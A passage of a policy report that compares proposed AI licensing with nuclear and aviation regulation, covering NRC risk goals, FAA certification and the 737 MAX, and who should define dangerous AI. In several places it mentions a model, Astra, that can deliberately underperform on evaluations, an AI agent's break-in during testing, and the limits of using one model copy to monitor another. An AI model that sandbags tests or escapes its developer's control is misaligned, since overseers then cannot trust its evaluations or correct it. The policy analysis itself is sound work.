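Actual accidents provide a rough check on the core-damage number. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and five have had large-scale meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times the NRC's limit. Most of those reactors were not under NRC rules, and newer designs should do better, but the comparison suggests that the estimates are at least in a sensible range.

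Estimates for individual plants can be much less reliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group critical of the NRC's use of risk studies, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. The first calculations put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah. Recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two.

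The Commission recognized such problems in 1990, when it decided that the estimates were too uncertain for numerical goals to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether its rules are strict enough. The staff tried to change this in March 2023, when it sent the commissioners a draft rule for advanced reactors that would have required every applicant to show that its plant met the health goals. The commissioners rejected that requirement, and the proposed rule instead lets each applicant suggest its own measure of overall risk. AI developers similarly write their own thresholds, but the NRC has to accept an applicant's measure before it issues a license.

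Regulators can struggle to define even a simple phrase. The 1986 policy suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation, but did not define "large". The staff spent years trying to define it, and concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the limit far stricter than the health goals, possibly by a factor of thousands. The Commission then gave up. An AI department might have as much trouble defining "most domains", and the technology it regulated would be changing faster.

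### What the calculation needs, and what AI lacks

A reactor risk study starts with events such as a broken pipe or a power failure. It then follows each possible sequence of equipment failures to see whether the core melts, whether the containment building holds, and how much radiation reaches people. An AI regulator would need an equivalent for each of these steps.

| What the study needs | Reactors | AI models |
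|---|---|---|
| Ways an accident can begin | Decades of plant records, plus engineering analysis | A short list, to which the break-ins during testing added new entries |
| Failure rates | Long records for pumps, valves and generators | Test results that may not hold for the next model or a cleverer attacker |
| How failures combine | Drawings that show which systems share power or cooling | No reliable way to trace dangerous behavior through a model's weights |
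| Harm after a failure | Models of melting fuel, weather, evacuation and radiation doses | Rough models for some cyberattacks and pandemics, and almost nothing for loss of control |

The third row matters because safety systems often fail together. If a plant has two backup generators that each fail to start 1 time in 100, both should fail only 1 time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But at Fukushima, the tsunami flooded nearly all the generators at once. An AI company that uses one copy of a model to monitor another has the same problem, because both copies may have the same blind spot. Multiplying their error rates could therefore greatly understate the chance that both fail.

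Astra can deliberately do badly on evaluations, so its test results might understate the danger, a problem that inspectors don't face with reactor equipment. The NRC has never solved the related problem of measuring the risk from human attackers. The 1983 version of its safety goals left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks. Many of the AI dangers that worry legislators involve someone deliberately using a model to cause harm, and the nuclear calculation omits deliberate harm.

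The goal also limits the risk to each neighbor, no matter how many neighbors there are. That makes little difference for a plant with 1,000 people nearby, but an AI model could endanger everyone. Applied to 340 million Americans, a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million would permit an average of 170 deaths a year. A 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed 1% of the population would meet that limit. Few voters would call that safe enough. Evaluators also could not tell whether a model's real risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 200.

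The safety committee's 1980 proposal would fit AI better, because it also limited the total number of deaths and gave extra weight to large accidents. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people counted as much as about 4,000 accidents that each killed one person. The Commission left this weighting out of the final goals.

### Promoting and policing in one body

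Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974 largely because the Atomic Energy Act required it both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. In hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, experts from the government's own laboratories doubted that the systems would work as predicted, and some testified that the AEC had discouraged them from raising their concerns. By then many people no longer believed the agency's assurances about safety, even when they were accurate.

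The new law gave the NRC "only one mission", safety, and moved research and promotion to another agency. The split made it easier for the regulator to say no. But the NRC would now be blamed for an accident and seldom for the harm caused by not building a plant. By the committee's own coal figures, delaying a large reactor by a year could cause between about 8 and 160 deaths if a coal plant ran instead. An AI regulator responsible only for safety would likewise have little reason to count the patients who might have benefited from a delayed model.

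Politicians of both parties now want the NRC to give more weight to such benefits. The agency's updated mission statement includes "enabling" the safe use of nuclear energy. In March 2026 its chairman, Ho Nieh, defined success as "shovels in the ground", though he also stressed safety and the NRC's independence as a regulator, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). A regulator should care whether good projects get built, but one that measures its success by construction starts has a reason to approve weak applications. The AEC's history suggests that such a change can damage public trust before it causes any accident.

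### Time, cost and the recent reforms

At the end of 2016, NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, asked the NRC to certify its first design. The staff finished its technical review in August 2020, and the NRC published the certification rule in January 2023, six years after the application. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing the application. Some of that money went to engineering that any careful company would have done, but only a large company or one with patient backers could afford the full amount.

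By the time the certificate arrived, NuScale had applied for approval of a more powerful version. AI developers would face this problem constantly. A six-year review of GPT-4 that started on its release in March 2023 would still have more than two years left.

The NRC approved NuScale's second design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application. The staff already knew the earlier version, which helped. White describes two ways of licensing that explain part of the difference. Under "licensing by order", officials judge each application mostly on its own, which suits new technology but makes decisions slow and unpredictable. In the 1970s, changing requirements forced companies to redesign reactors they were already building. Under "licensing by rule", the applicant shows that it meets published requirements. This is quicker for familiar designs, but the requirements may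 not fit a new one. An AI department would have to start with licensing by order, because nobody has yet written good requirements for AI.

A license also does not guarantee that a plant will be built. NuScale's first customers canceled their project in November 2023, after its estimated cost had risen sharply and too few utilities had signed up for the power. The White House's *Executive Order 14300* (2025) contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978 with the few authorized since. Licensing explains only part of this decline. Construction costs also rose, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected.

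Congress tried to speed up the NRC with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which lowered fees for advanced reactor companies and required the new mission statement. Trump's order of May 2025 went further, giving the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. If the agency is late, the order limits the fees it can collect but does not license the reactor automatically. The order also gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules on September 11, 2026, about ten weeks before that deadline.

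Early results on speed are good. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, said in 2026 that the agency had recently completed its fastest renewal of an already extended reactor license, in nearly half the time and at nearly half the cost that had been normal two years earlier (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, 2026). A renewal is a fairly easy case, though, because the plant has decades of operating records.

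Commissioner Bradley Crowell said at the same hearing that the NRC was meeting its goals because applications were arriving mostly one at a time. He expected more trouble when several companies with different technologies applied at once, and he worried that the agency might not have the right experts (EIN Presswire, *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). An AI regulator could face simultaneous applications for different technologies from its first day.

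### Shrinking the committee

The May 2025 order also required the NRC to cut the safety committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum and focus the committee's reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The NRC published a rule to do this on November 17, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17.

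Under the rule, the Commission will no longer have to send license renewals to the committee, which seems reasonable for plants that engineers know well. The rule also ends the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research and its right to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days. Losing these is more serious, because outside advisers are most useful when they raise questions the agency has not asked. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, and the Commission can still request extra reviews. The NRC expects to save $16.1 million in total, or less than $400,000 a year in its annualized estimates, which is very little for a nuclear regulator.

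The rule also excludes physical security and threat assessment from the committee's reviews. An AI board with the same limit could not examine whether a foreign government might steal a model's weights.

The NRC could take away the committee's duties that came from its own regulations, but not the duty to report on new reactors, which is in the statute. If Sanders and Casar want their board to survive an unfriendly president, their bill should specify which models the board must review and require it to publish its findings. Congress could still change those requirements later. The House has passed a bill that would put the order's limits on the reactor committee into law, and the Senate is now considering it.

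### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear licensing works partly because reactors are hard to hide and their fuel is hard to get. A power reactor takes years to build in plain view, and few plants in the world can enrich uranium. Training a frontier model requires thousands of scarce, advanced chips in a large data center, so a regulator could control training in a similar way. The scarcity of chips is less dependable than that of enriched uranium, because training keeps getting more efficient.

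AI resembles nuclear power much less once a model has been trained. Stolen weights fit on a hard drive, and running a model takes far less equipment than training it. The NRC can order a utility to shut down a reactor and send inspectors to confirm that it has, but no regulator could recall weights that a developer has already published.

People also agree much more about what a reactor can do than about what a superintelligence would do. When utilities began building nuclear plants, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown how radiation kills. Experts argued about how likely a large release of radioactive material was, but not about whether it would be harmful. AI researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence would try to escape human control. If the law required developers to prove that it would not, they might never be able to, and the licensing requirement would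 act as a ban. If the government had to prove the danger, it might not be able to until something had gone badly wrong.

Supporters of AI licensing can reply that the United States licensed dozens of reactors before anyone could calculate their risk. Regulators assumed that equipment would fail and asked whether the containment building would hold. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a model will not behave as trained and check whether it could escape the developer's computers. That would have been a good test before the Hugging Face break-in. It would help less after release, because an AI company sells customers access to the model itself, whereas a utility's customers get only electricity from the reactor.

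## Aviation: the Federal Aviation Administration and delegated certification

An airliner needs government approval before it carries passengers, just as a reactor does before it starts up. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, gives this approval but lets the manufacturer's employees make many of the findings it is based on. An AI department short of experts would be tempted to do the same. The best-known failure of this arrangement is the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

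### Three certificates

The FAA separately approves the design, the factory and each finished plane.

| Certificate | What the FAA decides | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the design meets the safety rules | Approving a trained model |
| Production | Whether the factory can build planes that match the design | Checking that customers get the approved model and not another version |
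| Airworthiness | Whether an individual plane matches the design and is safe to fly | Approving a particular use of the model, with its tools and permissions |

For a new airliner, the type certificate matters most. Once a manufacturer also has a production certificate, it can get airworthiness certificates for its planes "without further showing", according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. The last step, the airworthiness certificate, would matter more for AI, because a copy of a model that only answers questions is much less dangerous than an identical copy that can run programs and spend money.

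Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Issue of type certificate*, a company is "entitled" to a type certificate once it shows that its design meets the rules and the FAA makes the required findings, including that no feature makes the plane unsafe. The FAA can't deny a certificate on the grounds that airlines already have enough planes. No published description of the Sanders-Casar bill mentions a similar right for AI developers.

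Certification is slow even for a familiar design. Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX, the twelfth variation on a plane the FAA first certified in 1967, and got approval in March 2017. Under the Changed Product Rule, the parts of an older design that a change doesn't affect can stay under older regulations. A team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional regulators reviewed the MAX after the crashes and concluded, in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), that this rule worked for separate changes but not for the way changes add up and interact.

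AI developers update their models constantly, so a regulator would need some version of this rule to avoid starting over each time. But while engineers can usually tell which parts of a plane a new engine affects, nobody can reliably tell what additional training changes in a model.

### One in a billion

Under the FAA's main rule on system failures, the more harm a failure would do, the less often it may happen. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

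| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion |

Suppose a fleet flies 50 million hours a year.

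50,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.05 failures a year

The fleet should therefore have one catastrophic failure of a given type about every 20 years. A plane has many systems that could fail catastrophically, so if 100 types of failure each occurred at the limit, the fleet would lose five planes a year. In practice, most systems fail less often than the limit allows.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the Concorde program of the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that plane systems caused a tenth of them. That set the limit for all system failures together at one per 10 million hours. Checking every combination of failures against this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that a plane had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours.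 The assumptions were rough, but the FAA has kept the number because planes designed this way have had a good safety record.

With a few narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't allow a design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A low calculated probability also doesn't override experience showing that a failure can happen. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers show that they used a rigorous process to write, check and correct the design. An AI regulator would need something similar, but developers don't write a model's behavior line by line, so there is much less to check.

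A failure classed as "major" is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as one classed as "catastrophic", and a single broken part is allowed to cause it. Whoever picks the severity category therefore largely determines how safe the system has to be.

### Rules for features nobody foresaw

When a plane has a "novel or unusual design feature" that existing rules don't cover adequately, the FAA writes special conditions, which are regulations specific to that design. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special conditions*, they must make the plane as safe as the ordinary rules would. The FAA's *Special Conditions*, for example, proposed extra requirements for a small Cessna jet that Cranfield Aerospace had modified with new winglets and a system that automatically reduces the load on the wings. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, the conditions can also apply to a related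 model if the manufacturer later adds the same feature to it.

This would be useful to an AI department. Suppose its rules assumed that a model stops changing after approval, and a developer then built one that keeps learning from customers. The department could require new tests after a certain amount of learning, without rewriting the rules for every other developer.

Special conditions would work less well for abilities that a developer didn't plan. Cranfield knew about the new system because it had installed it. OpenAI discovered through testing that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and a regulator can't write a condition for an ability that nobody has found. The department would also have trouble deciding what counts as equally safe, since AI has no established level of safety to match. The FAA normally asks for public comments before it adopts special conditions, while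 OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning about it.

The tool also depends on the regulator recognizing that something is new. The software implicated in the 737 MAX crashes moved part of the tail in a way that "the regulations never accounted for", according to the international review quoted by FlightGlobal. The reviewers thought this should have led to an issue paper, which the FAA uses to work through unusual certification questions, but the FAA didn't know enough about the software to ask for one.

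### Boeing employees who work for the FAA

Boeing has an Organization Designation Authorization, which allows selected employees to check designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays these employees, but they are supposed to represent the public when they do this work. Congress mandated the program, according to Good Morning America.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything itself. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, while Boeing had more than a thousand people doing delegated work. Delegation also gives the government access to engineers who know the plane well. An AI department could get the same benefit by deputizing safety researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic, but these researchers would depend on the developer even more than the outside auditors in the FRONTIER Act would, because the auditors could have other clients.

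### How Boeing classified the software

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

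Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reviewed this decision in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and correct it without exceptional skill. It tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but didn't simulate a broken sensor, which would also have shaken the control column and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots in the test therefore had a much easier problem than the pilots who later crashed.

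The assumptions followed FAA guidance, and the FAA approved them. But in one of Boeing's own tests, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing did not give the FAA the test result, and no rule required it to.

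The category determined how often the system was allowed to fail. Airlines had about 387 MAX planes by March 2019. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, the "major" limit would allow about a dozen such failures a year across the fleet, while the "catastrophic" limit would allow one about every 860 years. Under the "catastrophic" category, Boeing also could not have relied on a single sensor.

### What the FAA didn't know

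In 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. One wrote that if they emphasized that it was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to call it MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the tail. They asked an employee who did delegated work for the FAA whether this was acceptable, and that employee approved.

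Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the House committee that its employees had repeatedly mentioned the software to regulators by name and called it new. That may be true, but the international reviewers found that FAA specialists could not have learned from Boeing's certification documents how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to lower speeds. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that an early safety document put the largest movement of the tail at 0.6 degrees, while the final version of MCAS could move it 2.5 degrees at a time. In March 2016, Boeing also asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, on the grounds that the system operated only far outside normal flight.

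### The two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the captain switched off the motor that moved the tail, and the crew landed safely. The captain reported several of the warnings to an engineer, but the plane took off the next morning with the same fault and a different crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

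In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had told pilots how to respond to the problem and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Its pilots had switched off the tail motor, as the procedure required, but the plane was still badly out of balance. They apparently switched the motor back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

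The grounding lasted until November 2020. The FAA (2022) lists three safety problems with the original software: it used one sensor, it could repeat its commands after resetting, and it had too much power to move the tail. Boeing changed all three.

### Who defined the hazard

Boeing chose the severity category, and the FAA approved it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that the FAA didn't completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that Boeing didn't flag MCAS.

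Yet the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The international reviewers warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every rule "does not necessarily ensure safety".

Delegation was only part of the problem. If FAA employees had done all the work themselves, they would still have started from Boeing's description of MCAS. The international reviewers recommended better communication and less bureaucracy, but took no position on whether delegation is desirable.

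Delegation let important warnings stay inside Boeing. The House committee found that in 2016 an employee authorized to act for the FAA had raised concerns about repeated activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and about faulty sensor data, the two problems that later proved fatal. The employee told colleagues at Boeing but not the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the House report, but a Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee investigation was also severe. It concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

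### The 2020 law and later findings

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and the FAA to approve the employees who do delegated work. For critical systems, the agency must also check assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates a finding. That last requirement is the law's best idea, because Boeing's classification depended on such an assumption.

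The act allows larger fines for pressuring delegated employees, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Shortly after it passed, the FAA accepted $1.21 million, a small fraction of the price of one airliner, to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

In February 2024, an expert panel that the act had required found that Boeing's reorganization had made it harder to interfere with delegated staff, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay and layoff decisions. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a delegated colleague to approve a MAX after the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards. The alleged pressure came years after the crashes, which suggests that rules against it are hard to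 enforce while the manufacturer controls the delegate's career.

Boeing also had problems in its factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not reinstalled four bolts. Nobody died. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's training and oversight, and found that the FAA had done too little to catch repeated problems with the company's records.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing, and in 2025 it renewed the company's authorization for three years. The agency took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX planes in 2019, then let Boeing issue them again in alternate weeks from September 2025. An AI regulator could likewise delegate a little at a time and take the power back if a developer abused it. Some of the FAA's older problems remain, and the inspector general's office lists two of its 14 recommendations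 from 2021 as open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

### A separate accident investigator

The NTSB told a Senate committee that it determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't write safety rules or certify planes. It can therefore criticize the FAA without having to defend an earlier approval of its own. In September 2019, before either crash investigation had finished, it sent the FAA seven recommendations, according to an NTSB release. The Department of Transportation must answer such recommendations within 90 days but may reject them.

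Manufacturers and airlines help with the investigation because they know the equipment, but the NTSB's own staff and board decide what caused the accident. People suing for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, which gives companies one less reason to withhold information. Flight recorders also help. Within weeks of the Lion Air crash, investigators could compare the two sensors and count each time the tail moved.

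An investigator like this would have been useful after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI chose which week its outside reviewers examined, but a public board with subpoena power could have chosen the dates. The board would also need developers to keep detailed records of what their agents do, because companies can delete logs and a model running on someone else's computer may leave none.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a national safety board for algorithms in 2016. The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on how Microsoft's security failures had let Chinese hackers read American officials' email. But it had no subpoena power, several members worked for technology companies, and the department dismissed the whole board in January 2025. An AI board would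 be less vulnerable to these problems if Congress created it by statute and required full-time members.

Such a board might also have a better claim to independence than an AI regulator, because if it only investigated, it would have none of the powers on which the Court based its decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Its members might still not be protected from dismissal, since Trump dismissed an NTSB member in May 2025 and the Court has not ruled on investigative boards.

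### Flight hours and AI tests

Aviation became safe largely by learning from failures. By 2019, the world's airlines averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Airlines and regulators also learn from incidents in which nobody is hurt. Since 1976, pilots and others have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a program run by NASA, and the FAA normally doesn't penalize them for accidental violations they report promptly. AI developers could set up a similar program now, because incidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions without doing serious harm are the equivalent of near misses.

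Even in aviation, experience can't prove that a failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour. As a rule of thumb, if a series of independent trials produces no failures, the true failure rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below three divided by the number of trials. Demonstrating such a low rate would therefore take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 60 years for a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year. Engineers instead rely on a combination of failure rates for individual parts, backup systems and experience from similar planes.

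AI developers have no such rates to combine, so they rely much more on testing the whole model. Suppose a developer completed 141,006 test runs of a new model, as many as Anthropic reviewed after the Hugging Face break-in, and the model never escaped.

3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1/47,000

The developer could claim only that fewer than about 1 in 47,000 runs would end in an escape. If customers started a million runs a day, that would still allow about 21 escapes a day. The claim also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Boeing's simulator tests did not resemble real use closely enough, even though the system was much simpler.

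Ordinary use of AI produces a large record of small errors, such as invented facts and faulty code. That record helps a regulator estimate how often a similar model will make similar errors. It is much weaker evidence about a new ability, such as finding unknown software flaws without help, because earlier models lacked that ability and the record would therefore contain few examples of its misuse.

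The FAA could also learn from accidents before the harm spread, which an AI regulator might not be able to do. After the Lion Air crash, it let the MAX keep flying and bet that pilots could handle another failure until Boeing finished the new software. A second crash killed 157 people, but the agency could then ground every MAX and study two wrecks with the same cause. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, taking the model offline would not stop the disease.

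## Who should define dangerous AI: the cases compared

The three bills, the developers' own policies and the three existing regulators put the power to define danger in different hands.

| Case | Who writes the threshold | What it measures | Who applies it | Who can change it, and how fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress, with tests left to a new department | Ability compared with people, power over humanity, training compute | The AI secretary, prosecutors and courts | Congress by a new law; the secretary can change the tests by rule, usually in a year or more | Companies, in federal court |
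| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Congress | Training compute | The energy secretary | The secretary proposes and Congress must approve, with no deadline | Companies, in federal court |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, with methods that an under secretary approves | Compute, company size, and benefits against catastrophic risk | Licensed auditors, and the commerce secretary in an emergency | Congress for the numbers; auditors can update their tests faster | Companies, within the department and in federal court |
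| Developers' own limits | Company managers | Abilities such as hacking and weapons work | The same managers | The managers, at any time | Nobody outside the company |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators and the Commission | Training compute, or equivalent capabilities or impact | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission, subject to objections for three to six months | Companies, in EU courts |
| Nuclear power | The NRC | Risk to neighbors and the chance of reactor damage | NRC staff and commissioners | The commissioners; the safety goals took seven years | Applicants and nearby opponents, in federal court |
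| Aviation | The FAA | How often a failure may happen, given its severity | The FAA, partly through manufacturers' employees | The FAA by rule, or by special conditions for one design | Manufacturers, before the NTSB or in federal court |

Lawsuits can correct mistakes in every case except the developers' own policies, but they mostly correct decisions that are too strict rather than too lenient. Nuclear law is a partial exception, since a reactor's neighbors can contest its license.

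Experts have a formal role in most of these cases, though never the final say.

| Body | Who appoints it | Must anyone hear it? | Is its advice public? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar advisory board | Probably the secretary | No known duty | Not specified | No |
| Auditors under the FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer must respond | Yes, with sensitive parts removed | No |
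| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI | Management considers its advice before a release | Only what OpenAI publishes | No |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | No duty to act on an alert | Alerts are confidential | No |
| NRC safety committee | The NRC's commissioners | Yes, on every new power reactor | Yes, except classified parts | No |
| NTSB | The president, with Senate consent | The Transportation Department must answer | Yes | No |

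The bodies differ mainly in whether the public can tell when someone has ignored their advice. The public can tell with the reactor committee but not with the EU's panel.

### Congress

Sanders and Casar want Congress itself to declare superintelligence illegal. The best argument for this is legitimacy, because whether a society should build machines that could overpower it is a political question, and voters can remove legislators who answer it badly. A statute is also harder to overturn in court than a regulation, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes.

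Congress knows less than a specialized agency, because its members and staff have to cover every subject. It is also slow. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. In 1997 Congress made this harder by requiring a 180-day wait before a new limit took effect. Eventually the unit of measurement became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which requires an act of Congress to change any definition, could easily lead to the same problems.

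Legislators have conflicts of interest too. In 2025, OpenAI's president and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch a political group with more than $100 million to spend on elections. A company may find it easier to get a senator to block a bill than to get a regulator to relax a test.

Congress seems able to decide which harms matter and what should happen to a company that risks causing them, but it is poorly placed to choose a passing score on a hacking test.

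### An agency

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a federal regulator to write the standards. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), each large developer would still publish its own safety framework, but the framework would have to meet the regulator's minimum standards. Developers would advise on those standards because they have the deepest technical knowledge, but they would not write them.

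To guard against a permissive regulator, the proposal would have Congress list five kinds of risk in the statute, and the agency could add to the list but not shorten it. Harmful manipulation is one of the five, so a developer could not drop it from its framework the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, but could not accept a lower margin of safety than before. Permissive officials could probably still argue that the margin was unchanged, because nobody can measure it precisely.

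In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado also favors having an agency define the term, though mainly to keep the rules from covering too many models. She would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation consult companies and update the definition as the technology changes.

A bill from Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, would start with research by having the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, self-preservation and independent goals in AI. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Sherman's office, says the government must do this because it is "not in the interest of Silicon Valley billionaires" to pay for it. That goes too far, since OpenAI itself discovered and reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations. But a company has less reason to look for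 a fault that would delay its next product. Self-awareness would make a poor legal threshold, because scientists have no accepted test for it even in animals.

An agency can change a definition faster than Congress, but not quickly. The Institute for Law & AI estimates that the notice-and-comment process takes several months to several years. A White House review of major rules typically adds several months, and another 30 to 60 days pass before a rule takes effect. Agencies can skip some of this for good cause. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling AI chips to China. Congress could also set shorter deadlines for AI rules.

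An agency may act without any published definition. ARI claimed in August 2026 that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The June executive order doesn't give officials the power to block releases, so they would have to rely on informal pressure or other laws, such as export controls. If the claim is right, federal officials already decide which AI is too dangerous, using a standard that companies can't prepare for or effectively challenge.

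### Outside experts

The Future of Life Institute's statement would ban superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, which would give scientists something close to a veto.

Experts outside the companies know more than most officials and have less to gain from a release, but they would struggle to reach a consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. If a ban could be lifted only once these experts agreed, it might last for decades, which its supporters would welcome but most developers would not.

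Even if every expert agreed that the risk of human extinction was 10%, experts could not settle whether to accept it by expertise alone. Scher and colleagues consider that risk plainly unacceptable, and most voters would surely agree. Whether to accept a 1 in 100,000 chance in exchange for cures for several cancers is a harder choice, and a computer scientist has no special authority to make it. The nuclear regulator divided the work sensibly. Its safety committee proposed numerical limits on deaths, and its commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, chose the final limits.

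### Developers

Developers know their models best and can change a threshold overnight. Casar objects to letting them decide according to their own tolerance for risk. That "is not how this works in any other industry", he told reporters, according to Roll Call. He is mostly right, although other industries do let companies make the first proposal. Boeing chose the severity category for its flight software, and reactor companies may soon propose their own measures of overall risk. But a regulator has to accept the proposal before anyone flies the plane or starts the reactor.

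ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that, over the past two years, all three leading developers weakened their safety promises or found ways around them. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause. When the same managers write, apply and revise the threshold, outsiders can't easily tell a justified correction from an excuse.

A law could use developers' knowledge without letting them decide what is too dangerous. ARI would have every framework specify which model behaviors or test results require the company to respond to a danger, and which require it to stop. If the company and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, work would halt until they settled the dispute, so doubt would count against the developer, as it does when a company applies for a license.

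### How much Congress may leave to an agency

Congress could state the general idea and let an agency supply the numbers, but three legal doctrines limit this.

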